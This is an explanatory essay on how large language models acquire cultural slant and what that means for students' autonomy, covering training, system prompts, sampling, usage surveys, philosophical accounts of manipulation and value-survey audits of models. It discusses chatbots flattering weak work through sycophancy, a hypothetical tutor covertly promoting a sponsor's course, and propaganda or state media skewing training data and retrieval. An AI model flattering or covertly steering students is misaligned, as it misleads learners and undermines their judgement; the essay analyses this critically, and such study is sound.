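# Cultural Slant and Manipulation in Large Language Models: What They Mean for Learners' Autonomy

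## How language models are built and used for study

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and has then been adapted by its developer to answer requests. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek are chatbots of this kind. Students ask them to explain a concept, shorten an article, suggest a topic or check a draft. Much of the output is plain fact that is the same in any country. But answers about history, politics, religion, family or career choice are often culture-bound, meaning that their facts, values or framing reflect some communities' perspective, whether or not the text makes this explicit. They may also have a slant, a consistent lean in what they include or how they frame it, even when every stated fact is correct.

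This matters for learners because studying partly involves making up one's own mind. Learner autonomy is the ability to form, examine and act on one's own judgements about what to believe and what to study. A slant that a student never notices is hard to examine. How often students miss a slant, and how much difference it makes, depends a good deal on how the systems work.

### From a typed question to an answer

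The usual answer to "Who invented the radio?" is Guglielmo Marconi in Italy and Alexander Popov in Russia. Russia honours Popov every year on Radio Day, and a Soviet campaign did much to build up his claim (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Same question, different history*). Popov demonstrated a receiver in St Petersburg in 1895, and Marconi applied for a British patent in 1896. A pupil who read only one of these facts would learn nothing false, but could credit a different inventor than a pupil who read only the other.

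Pretraining begins to shape a model's answers long before anyone asks a question. The developer gathers a huge amount of text, including textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites, according to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 empirical studies. The training program takes a passage and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text fluently. It has no table of inventors to look up. If English writing about early radio mostly mentions Marconi and Russian writing mostly mentions Popov, the model learns both patterns, each tied to its language. Guey and colleagues acknowledge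 that this alone may explain the national differences in their results.

A model can first pick up a perspective from the mix of languages and sources in its training data, which is very uneven. Some languages have far more text online than others, and in some, a government strongly influences what gets published. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model meant to represent languages more equitably, uses Russian as an example. Russian law suppresses content that contradicts official narratives, so Russian web pages on certain topics disproportionately carry one state-endorsed view. The developers therefore filtered their Russian data more strictly than the rest. This is a reasonable response, but it also means that a handful of engineers decided which Russian text their model would learn from.

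There is experimental evidence that this sort of content affects a model's output. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, describes earlier work on Chinese state-coordinated media. Researchers identified this material in multilingual training collections, continued a model's pretraining on it, and found that the model's output became more favourable to the Chinese government. Because the experiment isolated the effect of one source, it does not show how much that source influences a commercial model trained on thousands of others.

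A pretrained model continues text, so given "Who invented the radio?" it might produce nine more quiz questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further, and an important part of this is preference training. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate scoring model learns to predict these choices from many such comparisons. In a common version, it gives each answer a score, *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The developer then adjusts the LLM to produce answers with higher scores.

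A rater might be given two answers about who invented the radio. One is a single sentence naming Marconi. The other is a paragraph on Marconi, Popov and Nikola Tesla, which explains that the credit depends on what counts as "inventing". A rater who learned about Marconi at school, and whose guidelines ask for brevity, may well choose the short answer. A rater in Moscow who learned about Popov instead might mark it wrong. The developer's choice of raters and guidelines can shape thousands of such decisions, and users rarely learn about either. Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them, so this stage can encourage sycophancy, which means pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy.

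The operator is the company, school or app maker that runs the product. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the student's text and that the student often cannot see. The operator may use this prompt to ask for short answers, forbid finished essays or tell the model to follow a national curriculum. An instruction to follow a national curriculum could by itself determine the model's answer to the radio question. *What LLMs Must Forget to Teach Effectively* (2026) gives a benign example from courses in premodern Japanese, where three tools use system prompts to turn a know-it-all assistant into a partner that supports students while they build their own skills. The paper prints those prompts beside transcripts of real exchanges, but many operators publish neither.

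System prompts also complicate the research. An audit is a study that puts fixed questions to a model and analyses the answers without measuring any effect on people. Audits often leave out system prompts. Guey and colleagues, for example, sent each question without any instructions. This tests the model by itself, but the answers a student gets from a commercial app depend on both the model and the operator's instructions.

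The student's prompt comes next, and both its wording and its language affect the answer. "Who invented the radio?" calls for one name, while "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?" mentions two. When given no instruction about language, the models in the same audit replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, and asking in Russian made them more likely to mention Popov. Some products also add material at this point, such as earlier conversations with the same user or web pages that a search has just fetched, so the student's own words may be a small part of what the model receives.

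The model then produces a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer so far is "The inventor of radio was" and that "Guglielmo" has a probability of 70%, "Alexander" 20% and "Nikola" 10%. Chat products commonly draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely one. This is called sampling. A setting known as the temperature, T, controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.7, the 70, 20 and 10 become roughly 81, 14 and 5. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model predicts the next one from there. After "Alexander", "Popov" becomes very likely, and the rest of the paragraph will probably be about him.

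Two students can therefore type the same words and read different histories, with nothing on the screen to warn them. On the invented numbers, five attempts would all begin with "Guglielmo" only about 36% of the time. Guey and colleagues used this same temperature and sent every prompt five times to each model, for good reason, since one screenshot of one answer is weak evidence about a model. (Real answers to this question usually mention more than one claimant, so the toy example exaggerates the stakes of a single draw.)

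Students see little of this. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes the Little Language Machine, a classroom tool meant to show them more. Learners choose or write a small collection of texts, pick a model size and watch the model train. Because the model is trained only on those texts, it is easy to see how much it depends on its sources. Most learners, though, still use LLMs without ever having looked inside one.

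### Two senses of manipulation

People who write about LLMs use "manipulation" in two senses. It can mean that a model's answers change what a student believes or chooses by bypassing the student's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. It can also mean that developers, operators or people who publish on the web steer a model's output towards their own ends.

Publishers are the least obvious members of that group because they need no access to the model. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that in February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. Whether or not the organisers intended it, programs that collect training text could pick up these pages from the open web. Publishers can also influence a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, since a new article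 can affect its output without any training. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* therefore examines both the training data and how retrieving state media affects a model's answers.

Not all steering is manipulation. The filtering of Russian data and the instructions to the Japanese tutors were both steering, but the people responsible published what they had done and why. An operator who secretly told a homework helper to favour one party's account of a war would be doing something morally quite different, even though the technique would be similar.

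Manipulation of a model and manipulation of a student require separate evidence. Proof that propaganda has changed a model's output does not show that any student's belief has changed, since the student may have checked the claim, disagreed with it, or never asked about it. A model that nobody set out to steer can still shift a student's view because the text it learned from leaned one way. It is then hard to say who should answer for the influence, since nobody intended it.

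### How many students use these tools, and for what

Students now commonly use language models. The widest survey is PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The headline figures come from *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) cover the United States. The main source for British undergraduates is Stephenson and Armstrong's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, published by the Higher Education Policy Institute.

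| Survey | Who took part | When | Use for study |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | More than 760,000 students aged 15, in 91 countries and economies | 2025 | 46% in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn |
| Common Sense Media | 1,017 US teenagers aged 13–17 | April–May 2026 | 70% use AI tools for schoolwork |
| Pew Research Center | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17 | September–October 2025 | 54% have used chatbots for schoolwork |
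| Stephenson and Armstrong | 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates | December 2025 | 94% use generative AI to help with assessed work |

The two American figures differ by more than they would if they measured the same thing. Common Sense Media asked half a year later than Pew and about "AI tools", which include writing aids such as Grammarly, while Pew asked about chatbots. Pew's own question also changed. In 2024, 26% of American teenagers told Pew that they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The later 54% covers every chatbot, so some of the doubling may come from the change in the question. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives the newest figure, four in five American teenagers in late October 2026, but that figure combines schoolwork and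 emotional support.

Students who have used a chatbot don't necessarily rely on one. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA report, finds that about one student in five uses AI for schoolwork almost daily on average across OECD countries, and that 14% never or almost never use it for any of the purposes in the questionnaire. The most common purpose was "to help me learn", the vaguest option, followed by preliminary research on a new topic, drafting, and summarising a set text.

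Among British undergraduates surveyed, 61% had asked an AI tool to explain concepts when preparing assessed work, 49% to summarise an article and 40% to suggest ideas for research. Only 12% had put AI-generated text straight into an assignment, up from 3% two years earlier. The three more common uses matter more for cultural slant than the cheating that public debate has focused on, because explanations, summaries and lists of research ideas all involve choosing what to include and what to leave out.

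Common Sense Media found that 63% of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork get answers from it in some form, including 25% who use an answer exactly as it comes, and that 77% use it for help without a direct answer, such as brainstorming or checking finished work. Most of them (68%) use general products such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and only 14% use dedicated tutors such as Khanmigo. The typical student therefore uses AI with a system prompt that a technology company wrote for all users, and seldom with one that a teacher wrote for a class.

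All these figures are self-reported by students. They measure how often students use language models and for what kinds of task, but not for which subjects, so they cannot show how often students ask about contested history compared with quadratic equations.

### A chatbot beside a textbook and a search page

Textbooks have never been neutral about inventors. Nations use school curricula, among other means, to choose and celebrate their heroes, and an Italian textbook may treat Marconi much as a Russian one treats Popov. But a textbook's slant is at least public, because the book has named authors and a publisher, every pupil in the class has the same page, and a teacher, parent or foreign historian can read it and object. A search page also steers readers by ranking its results, but it shows several of them with their addresses, and readers have to open some and notice where they disagree.

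A chatbot usually returns a single answer tailored to the asker's wording, language and sometimes past conversations. It may list sources, but often shows few or none. The system has already compared and combined the material before the student starts to read. Delikoura and colleagues write that this saves effort but can also have a drawback, because learners have less need to find and integrate material themselves, and research suggests that they often engage with it less deeply. A classmate who asks the same thing may also get a different answer, and so may not see the same slant or be able to point it out.

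The contrast is getting less sharp. Search pages now often open with an AI-generated summary, and 12% of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey usually start with that kind of search when they are stuck, while 10% start with an AI app. Students also still use other sources. In Britain, 37% rely more on AI than on textbooks, web pages and lecture notes, 34% rely more on those sources, and the rest use both equally, according to Stephenson and Armstrong. Only 8% mostly use AI and rarely use anything else. Every week, 53% use AI to find or understand traditional sources, so many students consult a chatbot before they open a book, and it affects which book they choose.

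## What learner autonomy requires and when influence becomes manipulation

A student can let a chatbot choose their next book without giving up any freedom, as people often do with librarians. Whether it matters that a chatbot is choosing depends on what autonomy is, and philosophers and psychologists do not entirely agree on that.

### Abilities, options and independence

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. He thought autonomy requires the mental abilities to form plans and see how to carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others.

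Raz used two invented characters to show why autonomy requires options. One lives in a pit and can decide only trivial things, such as when to eat or sleep. The other shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so her every decision is about staying alive. Both make choices all day, but neither has much say in what kind of life to lead. Raz also held that variety matters more than number. A buyer offered a hundred identical houses has almost no choice, and would have more with just a town flat and a suburban house. By this standard, a chatbot that answers "What could I study?" with ten branches of software engineering has given the learner few options.

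Philosophers disagree about how wide the range of options has to be. Raz's word "adequate" suggests a threshold, but Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that it is better to ask which range would be best for a person. He adds that either standard is harder to meet than people usually assume. Wall also thinks that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range, which Raz denied. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* similarly argues that Raz goes too far in claiming that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. This debate has some bearing on chatbots that decline to explain a discredited political view. A history student can want to understand such a view without wanting to live by it, so missing the explanation is a smaller loss than losing an option in Raz's sense, though it may still make the student's judgement of the period worse.

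Coercion and manipulation both threaten a person's independence, but coercion takes options away, while manipulation distorts how the person decides between the options they still have. Raz saw both as subjecting one person's will to another's.

### Options on paper and in practice

A person can have an option and be unable to use it. The economist Amartya Sen therefore distinguished resources from capabilities, which are what a person is able to do or be. A bicycle gives most people a way to get around, but not someone who cannot ride. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, apply this approach to AI because people in different circumstances get very different amounts of well-being from the same resource. They also use the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which includes practical reason and "senses, imagination and thought".

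Anyone with a chatbot account has the formal option of asking, "What would a critic of this summary say?" But this is a real capability only for a student who suspects that there are critics, can follow the reply, and has time to ask before the essay is due. Better-taught students are more likely to meet those conditions, so the same chatbot may expand one student's real options but not another's.

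Internet access is very unequal. According to Brookings' *Feminist and Global South perspectives on AI-supported learning environments*, 27% of people in low-income countries are online, compared with more than 93% in high-income ones. Among 15- to 24-year-olds in low-income countries, 10% of girls and young women are online, compared with 22% of boys and young men. Brookings adds that some girls, especially in South Asia, have access to a device but little say over how they use it, which is almost exactly Sen's distinction.

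The philosophers Aleksandra Vučković and Vlasta Sikimić have examined AI in education as a matter of global justice. Summarising their work for SEFI, the European engineering education society, Sikimić writes that AI can help disadvantaged students, for instance through automatic translation or by reaching remote places, provided that everyone has access to the technology and a few companies do not monopolise it. She also wants education with AI to pass on "our moral and epistemic values". In a global setting, it matters whose values "our" refers to. According to UNESCO's *AI and the future of education*, unequal access determines both who can use AI and whose knowledge, values and languages dominate it. If that is right, giving every student the same chatbot would solve the problem of access but could make this dominance worse.

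The philosopher of education Harry Brighouse argues that schools should teach children how to find out about and judge different ways of life, because the way of life that suits the parents may not suit the child. A gay teenager in a strict religious community, for example, has a fair chance of living well only with these skills. In *School Choice and Social Justice* (2000), Brighouse calls this autonomy-facilitating education and contrasts it with education that promotes autonomy by urging pupils to live independently. A pupil who has learned to weigh the alternatives may still decide to follow a priest or a parent. Applied to LLMs, this sets a fairly modest standard. Pupils should become able to examine the answers, but the answers need not be perfectly neutral.

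### Feeling self-directed

Psychologists usually study autonomy as an experience. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory holds that people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). *Tools or crutches?* (Balzan, Angeli and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from this tradition, in which autonomy is "the experience of volition and willingness". People are autonomous in this sense when they endorse their own actions and thoughts rather than feel pushed into them. A related idea is the perceived locus of causality, which is whether people feel that their actions come from themselves or from something outside them.

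The theory is useful in schools. Balzan and colleagues cite research linking motivation by pressure to worse performance, and motivation by interest or self-chosen goals to better performance. But students' feeling of autonomy may not match whether they meet the conditions that Raz described. Suppose a chatbot repeatedly suggests engineering to a student and never mentions nursing, and the student happily comes to see engineering as a personal choice. A questionnaire would probably record high autonomy. A classmate whose strict teacher insists on three opposing sources might report feeling pushed, despite having more options and being better able to judge them. Questionnaires about felt autonomy are therefore poor at detecting influence that people do not notice.

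### Autonomy budgeting

Balzan and colleagues try to combine the psychological and philosophical ideas. They divide human autonomy into cognitive autonomy (control over one's own thinking, such as planning and correcting errors), epistemic autonomy (the ability to evaluate knowledge gained through other people and technology) and political autonomy (the capacity to question power and act as a citizen). In their account, the feeling of autonomy emerges from all three. "Autonomy budgeting" is their procedure for discussing who gains and who loses when a school introduces generative AI.

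A history teacher might use it to decide whether pupils should summarise sources on the invention of radio with a chatbot. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the actors. Balzan and colleagues borrow from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that counts tools and institutions as actors alongside people, so the list would include the pupils, the teacher, the chatbot and probably the company that runs it.
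2. Describe the autonomy each one has now. The pupils currently select what goes into a summary and judge whether the result is fair.
3. Work out what the change would shift. The chatbot would do the selecting.
4. Discuss the consequences. The class would save time, but pupils would get less practice at deciding what matters in a source.
5. Compare the situation before and after, asking whether every person keeps a meaningful share.
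6. Choose a policy. The teacher might have pupils write their own summary first and then compare it with the chatbot's.

In their examples, students hand over progressively more of the work. A student who uses an LLM to look something up delegates little judgement, though the habit may weaken memory. Asking for a summary delegates more, because summarising normally involves evaluating knowledge twice, first when choosing what to include and again when checking the finished text, and the LLM takes over the first of these. A beginner who has an LLM solve a programming exercise hands over the learning itself, but can at least run the program to see whether it works. A history summary can't be checked as quickly, and a student who has not read the sources would find it hard to notice what is missing.

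The method is less precise than the word "budget" implies. A budget needs a common unit, and nobody has one for the three kinds of autonomy. Balzan and colleagues recommend description over numbers, but two teachers could follow every step, agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether pupils had lost autonomy overall. The word "autonomy" also changes meaning, since a machine's autonomy is roughly its ability to act without human approval, while a pupil's includes judgement and self-government. Autonomy therefore does not simply pass from one to the other. Balzan and colleagues accept that total autonomy may grow, stay level or shrink, and say that they have not yet tested the framework. They suggest surveys, interviews, classroom experiments that compare looking up, summarising and solving, and logs showing how often students check sources or revise. The logs seem the most promising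 for studying slant, because they record what students do and not only how free they feel.

### What makes influence manipulative

Persuasion is communication that changes beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is harder to define. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes it broadly as a means of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do, but a good argument can do that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with an imaginary case in which Irving has given Tonya reasons to do something but failed to convince her. He could now charm her, exaggerate the advantages or make her feel guilty. A chatbot can produce text that does any of these things.

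Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, shows why manipulation can't be defined as influence that bypasses a person's judgement, although it is usually roughly described that way. Charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without clearly bypassing reason. People also often believe a credible witness without consciously weighing the matter, although the witness has not manipulated them. Philosophers have therefore looked for a more exact definition.

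Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. As Klenk reports the idea, the victim is unaware of the influence or could not easily become aware of it. This separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which are both open. However, it is unclear whether the aim, the psychological mechanism or the origin of the message has to be hidden. If a hidden origin is enough, all undeclared AI text is manipulative. Klenk also gives counterexamples in which the manipulation is not hidden. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and the buyers know why. Some companies make a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, even though they can see what is happening. Defining manipulation as hidden also implies that exposing it ends it, which makes it tempting to tell victims to be more alert instead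 of making the manipulator stop. Schools that respond to slant in chatbots only by teaching students to spot it run some risk of doing this.

On Robert Noggle's account, a manipulator intends to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the norms that apply to them. For example, beliefs should fit the evidence, and guilt should fit what one has done. Klenk points out that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint, and the speaker's intention explains the difference because the wording is the same. A weakness of this account is that harm can occur without the intention. In Klenk's example, a website owner has software test several page designs and automatically install the one that sells most. That page may work by trickery that nobody planned.

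Klenk instead defines manipulation by indifference. Influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect and the means were not chosen to reveal reasons to the person. The website owner, for example, wanted sales and did not care how the page produced them. "Aim" here can mean a system's function, so the account covers software that has no intentions. Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. This method is attractive for research, but someone has to write the answer used for comparison, and that person will also have a perspective. Klenk also acknowledges the more basic problem that generative AI might turn out to be manipulative by definition, which would make the concept useless for telling good uses from bad ones.

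### Three chatbot tutors

The accounts give different verdicts on systems that students might plausibly use.

| What the tutor does | Hidden influence | Departure from norms | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a sponsor's course, on the operator's instructions | Manipulative unless students know about the deal | Manipulative if the operator means to mislead them | Manipulative unless the recommendation gives honest reasons |
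| Flatters weak work | Manipulative if students do not realise | Manipulative only if someone intends it | Manipulative |
| Gives an accurate summary with a slant that nobody intended or noticed | Depends on how strictly one reads the definition | Not manipulative | Probably not manipulative |

In the sponsored case, the operator's system prompt might say "When students ask about exams, recommend this course." If nobody tells the students and the operator knows that a free course would suit them better, this counts as manipulation on all three accounts. The accounts differ on whether disclosure would change that. If manipulation has to be hidden, a small "sponsored" label could end it, but that seems too easy a fix when the reader is fourteen and in a hurry. On Klenk's account, the label matters less than the content of the recommendation. A fair comparison of the syllabus, the price and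 the free alternatives gives a student reasons, even if the operator hopes to earn a commission, whereas "Most top students take this course" mainly pressures the student to enroll.

Flattery is harder to classify because preference training can produce it without anyone intending it. A student who takes the praise at face value is under a hidden influence, but one who knows that chatbots flatter and enjoys it anyway resembles the buyers who recognise the smell of cookies. On Noggle's account, the developer is not to blame for accidental flattery, but that changes if the company discovers it and keeps it because students come back more often. Klenk's account fits flattery best, since the training rewarded what raters liked. But it may be too broad, because the same training also produces accurate praise for good essays, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

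A slanted summary of early radio might describe Marconi's patent and company correctly but never mention Popov. The student does not notice the omission, so the influence is hidden in the ordinary sense. But Susser and colleagues' fuller definition of manipulation also involves targeting and exploiting a weakness in someone's decision-making, and nobody has targeted this student. Nobody intended to depart from a norm either. Klenk's account requires an influence aimed at some effect, and the omission has no obvious aim, since the system was summarising and the slant came from its sources.

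Most culture-bound answers are probably of this last kind, and "manipulation" is the wrong word for them. Raz's requirement of independence hardly applies to an accident of the training data, because it concerns what people do to one another (*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls the account "deeply relational"). But such an accident can still affect a student's autonomy by hiding options or leaving the student less able to judge what a text is worth.

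### The argument that reliance reduces autonomy

The worry about LLMs and learners can be set out as an argument:

1. Learners rely on LLMs for much of what they read.
2. The answers present a limited set of perspectives as neutral.
3. The answers change learners' beliefs in ways that learners do not notice.
4. Autonomy requires a real range of options, and influences that people can inspect.

Therefore, relying on LLMs reduces learners' autonomy.

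Premise 1 applies more to some learners than to others, since most British undergraduates still use other sources alongside AI. The evidence on premise 2 comes from value surveys given to models and comparisons across languages, and the evidence on premise 3 comes from experiments on people. Premise 4 comes from philosophy, though part of it can be tested. Klenk observes that many people assume manipulation damages autonomy, but that researchers have yet to confirm this empirically.

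Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a teacher or a library book may supply the perspective that the chatbot left out. "Reduces" also implies a comparison, but the premises include no baseline. Without the chatbot, a student might have read three good books, one bad website or nothing.

When Raz wrote about options, he was thinking of things a person might do or become, such as taking up a career or joining a religion. Hearing only about engineering might close off options of this kind, but hearing only about Marconi does not. The concern about options is therefore strongest when students ask what to study or how to live, and weaker when they ask for facts, where the main loss is of epistemic autonomy.

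The argument also combines two complaints, either of which could be right without the other, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other. A chatbot that never mentions nursing may narrow a student's options without changing any of the student's beliefs, so the complaint about narrowed options does not need premise 3. A student who knows every option can still be swayed without noticing, so the complaint about unnoticed influence does not need premise 2.

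### Teachers, textbooks and trust

One objection is that schools already influence pupils in all these ways. Teachers choose the examples and ministries approve the textbooks. Both persuade, and good lessons change minds. Pupils take most of what they learn on trust, because nobody can repeat every experiment or visit every archive. If culture-bound influence accepted on trust reduced autonomy, compulsory schooling would be a much bigger threat to it than any chatbot.

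Learners can rely on others for knowledge and still be autonomous. Balzan and colleagues note that David Hume stressed the need to trust expertise and that Thomas Reid also considered reliance on other people's knowledge central. Their definition of epistemic autonomy therefore requires people to evaluate knowledge within a network of others rather than work everything out alone. A student who accepts a chatbot's answer about the boiling point of ethanol loses no significant autonomy.

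But trust can be well or badly placed. *Beyond Tools* (Chen, 2025) compares weather forecasting with social media. Few people could produce a forecast, but it is reasonable to depend on one because scientists, forecasters and the public broadly share an interest in accuracy. People can also check a forecast against the next day's weather. Social media platforms use secret algorithms to select posts that hold attention, so their users depend on a system whose purpose differs from their own.

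LLMs fall somewhere in between. Their developers want answers that are accurate and that people like. Students can check a calculation, but no later event will show them that a summary of a colonial war left out something important. A chatbot's slant is also harder for outsiders to spot than a textbook's.

Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education*. They argue that LLMs make knowledge more uniform over time, serve profit more than truth, and enter universities without the checks that academic work normally goes through. Students and academics then risk becoming "epistemic consumers", who use knowledge but no longer create it. This argument is theoretical, and it compares LLMs with a flattering picture of universities. Lindebaum and colleagues admit that the ideal they defend, Wilhelm von Humboldt's community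 of free inquiry, rarely existed in practice, and textbook publishers also seek profit.

The point about uniformity is more troubling. National textbooks may each be one-sided, but they lean in different directions. If students in forty countries use the same few models, their sources may disagree less. A student who would have read only one textbook anyway is harmed when they look for a second opinion and the classmate, the website and the teacher's worksheet all draw on the same model.

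A chatbot also has advantages over a textbook. It can answer "What would a Russian historian say?", and a shy student can repeat the question ten times without embarrassment. For pupils whose only history book comes from a government that censors the subject, a foreign chatbot may be the first place they encounter the other side. The objection therefore shows that culture-bound influence does not always reduce autonomy, but it does not show that LLMs are harmless. Whether they harm a particular student depends on what the student would have read instead and how easily the student could discover the slant in either source.

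### Is autonomy a universal value?

Another objection is that the ideal of autonomy may itself reflect one culture's values. Raz, Brighouse and the founders of self-determination theory all worked in Western universities. Critics who fault LLMs for spreading one culture's values may therefore be doing the same when they judge LLMs by their effect on autonomy.

*Designing Culturally Aware Learning Analytics* (Viberg, Jivet and Scheffel, 2023) summarises the dispute among psychologists. Sheena Iyengar and Sanford DeVoe (2003) doubted that choice motivates people everywhere and questioned how far Eastern learners value autonomy. Some of the best-known evidence comes from experiments that Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 1999, in which children in California solved anagrams. Some children picked the type of puzzle themselves, while others were told that an experimenter or their mother had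 picked it. Anglo-American children did best when they chose for themselves, while Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen.

Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and colleagues (2003) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various individualist and collectivist cultural practices. Some people followed a practice because of outside pressure or to avoid guilt, and others because they agreed with it. In all four countries, people who followed the practices more out of agreement reported greater well-being.

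These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the anagram experiment varied who made the choice, while the four-country study measured whether people endorsed what they did. A girl who trusts her mother's judgement can wholeheartedly endorse doing a puzzle her mother picked. Viberg and colleagues describe a similar distinction by the psychologist Heidi Keller. One kind of autonomy is control over one's own intentions and wishes, which is more prominent in Western cities. The other is the responsibility to carry out tasks reliably by oneself, which Keller associates with subsistence farming families. Autonomy may be valuable in many places but take a different form in each.

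The evidence for universality is limited. A correlation between endorsement and well-being in four countries does not show that one causes the other, or that every society ought to rank autonomy highly, which is a moral question. It also concerns felt autonomy, so it offers little direct support for Raz's demand for a wide range of options. Raz thought autonomy essential to living well in societies whose institutions assume that people choose their own jobs and partners, but allowed that people elsewhere could flourish without it.

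Methods of supporting independent study do not always work across cultures either. Viberg and colleagues cite a study by René Kizilcec and Geoffrey Cohen (2017) in which a short writing exercise about goals raised attainment on online courses in individualist countries such as the United States and Germany, but not in collectivist ones such as China. Teachers in Europe expected data on learning to help students make decisions, while those in Latin America saw more value in tools that helped teachers make decisions.

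Autonomy in a weaker sense matters even to learners who do not prize individual choice. A student who wants to follow her family's advice still has an interest in knowing whether it really comes from her family, from a tradition they share, or from a company selling a course. Researchers should therefore not measure autonomy by counting how often students decide alone. "Follow your own passion" is culture-bound advice, and a chatbot that gives it to a student who would rather choose a career with her parents does not obviously make her more autonomous.

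## Value surveys given to models

Whether LLMs offer students a limited set of perspectives is partly a question about values. To study this, researchers often give models the same questionnaires that social scientists give to people. The method takes few resources and gives every model a score, so the results are easy to compare but also easy to overinterpret.

### Placing a model on a map of values

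Studies usually compare models' answers with a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed to compare countries. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, gender equality and taking part in public life. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, obedience to authority, established family norms) to secular-rational ones. The data come from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which use the same questions with large representative samples in more than 100 countries.

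Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put chatbots on this map, and several later papers follow their procedure:

1. Take the ten survey questions behind the map. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's most important goals and the qualities children should learn at home.
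2. Tell the model that it is "an average human being" answering a survey, ask each question, and allow only a number or a listed option as the reply, with no reasons.
3. Turn each answer into a distance from the human average by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If people averaged 4 out of 10 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, with a standard deviation of 3 (invented figures), an answer of 10 would become +2.
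4. Reduce the ten numbers to two. Principal component analysis finds which answers tend to go together among people and combines them into weighted sums. The model's answers get the same weights.
5. Rescale the sums to fit the published map. The horizontal position is 1.81 times the first sum plus 0.38, and the vertical position is 1.61 times the second minus 0.01.
6. Repeat with other wordings, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", average the positions, and measure the straight-line distance to each country's average.

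The two sums capture 39% of the variation in people's answers, so the map omits most of the differences between respondents. The question about pride in one's nationality also doesn't quite suit a chatbot, which has no nationality. Because the prompt mentions an average human being, the answers probably indicate what sort of person the model describes when nobody in particular is named.

### A lean that many models share

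The 2024 version of the paper covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and all five were on the self-expression side. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). The models varied much more on the vertical axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were fairly secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and the other two were near the world average. "Western" is therefore a loose label for these results, because the models were consistent on only one axis.

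Naming a country in the prompt brought the newer models closer to that country's values in 71–81% of cases, but few students state their nationality when they ask for help with an essay. Job titles seem to matter less. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five freely downloadable models answer survey questions as people in 234 occupations. The answers were more secular for accounting and cybersecurity jobs and more traditional for religious jobs, but in most fields they still leaned toward self-expression values, and those for education research were close to Protestant Europe's. Writing "You are a teacher" in a system prompt probably does not remove a model's cultural slant.

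More recent models have a similar default. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. They asked each model to estimate what share of a population would choose each option, which can be compared more fairly with a national average than a single answer can. When the prompt named no country, the models' positions on the paper's map were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey result. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model that always gave the midpoint would have done better. These distances can't be compared with Tao and colleagues' because the two maps use different scales.

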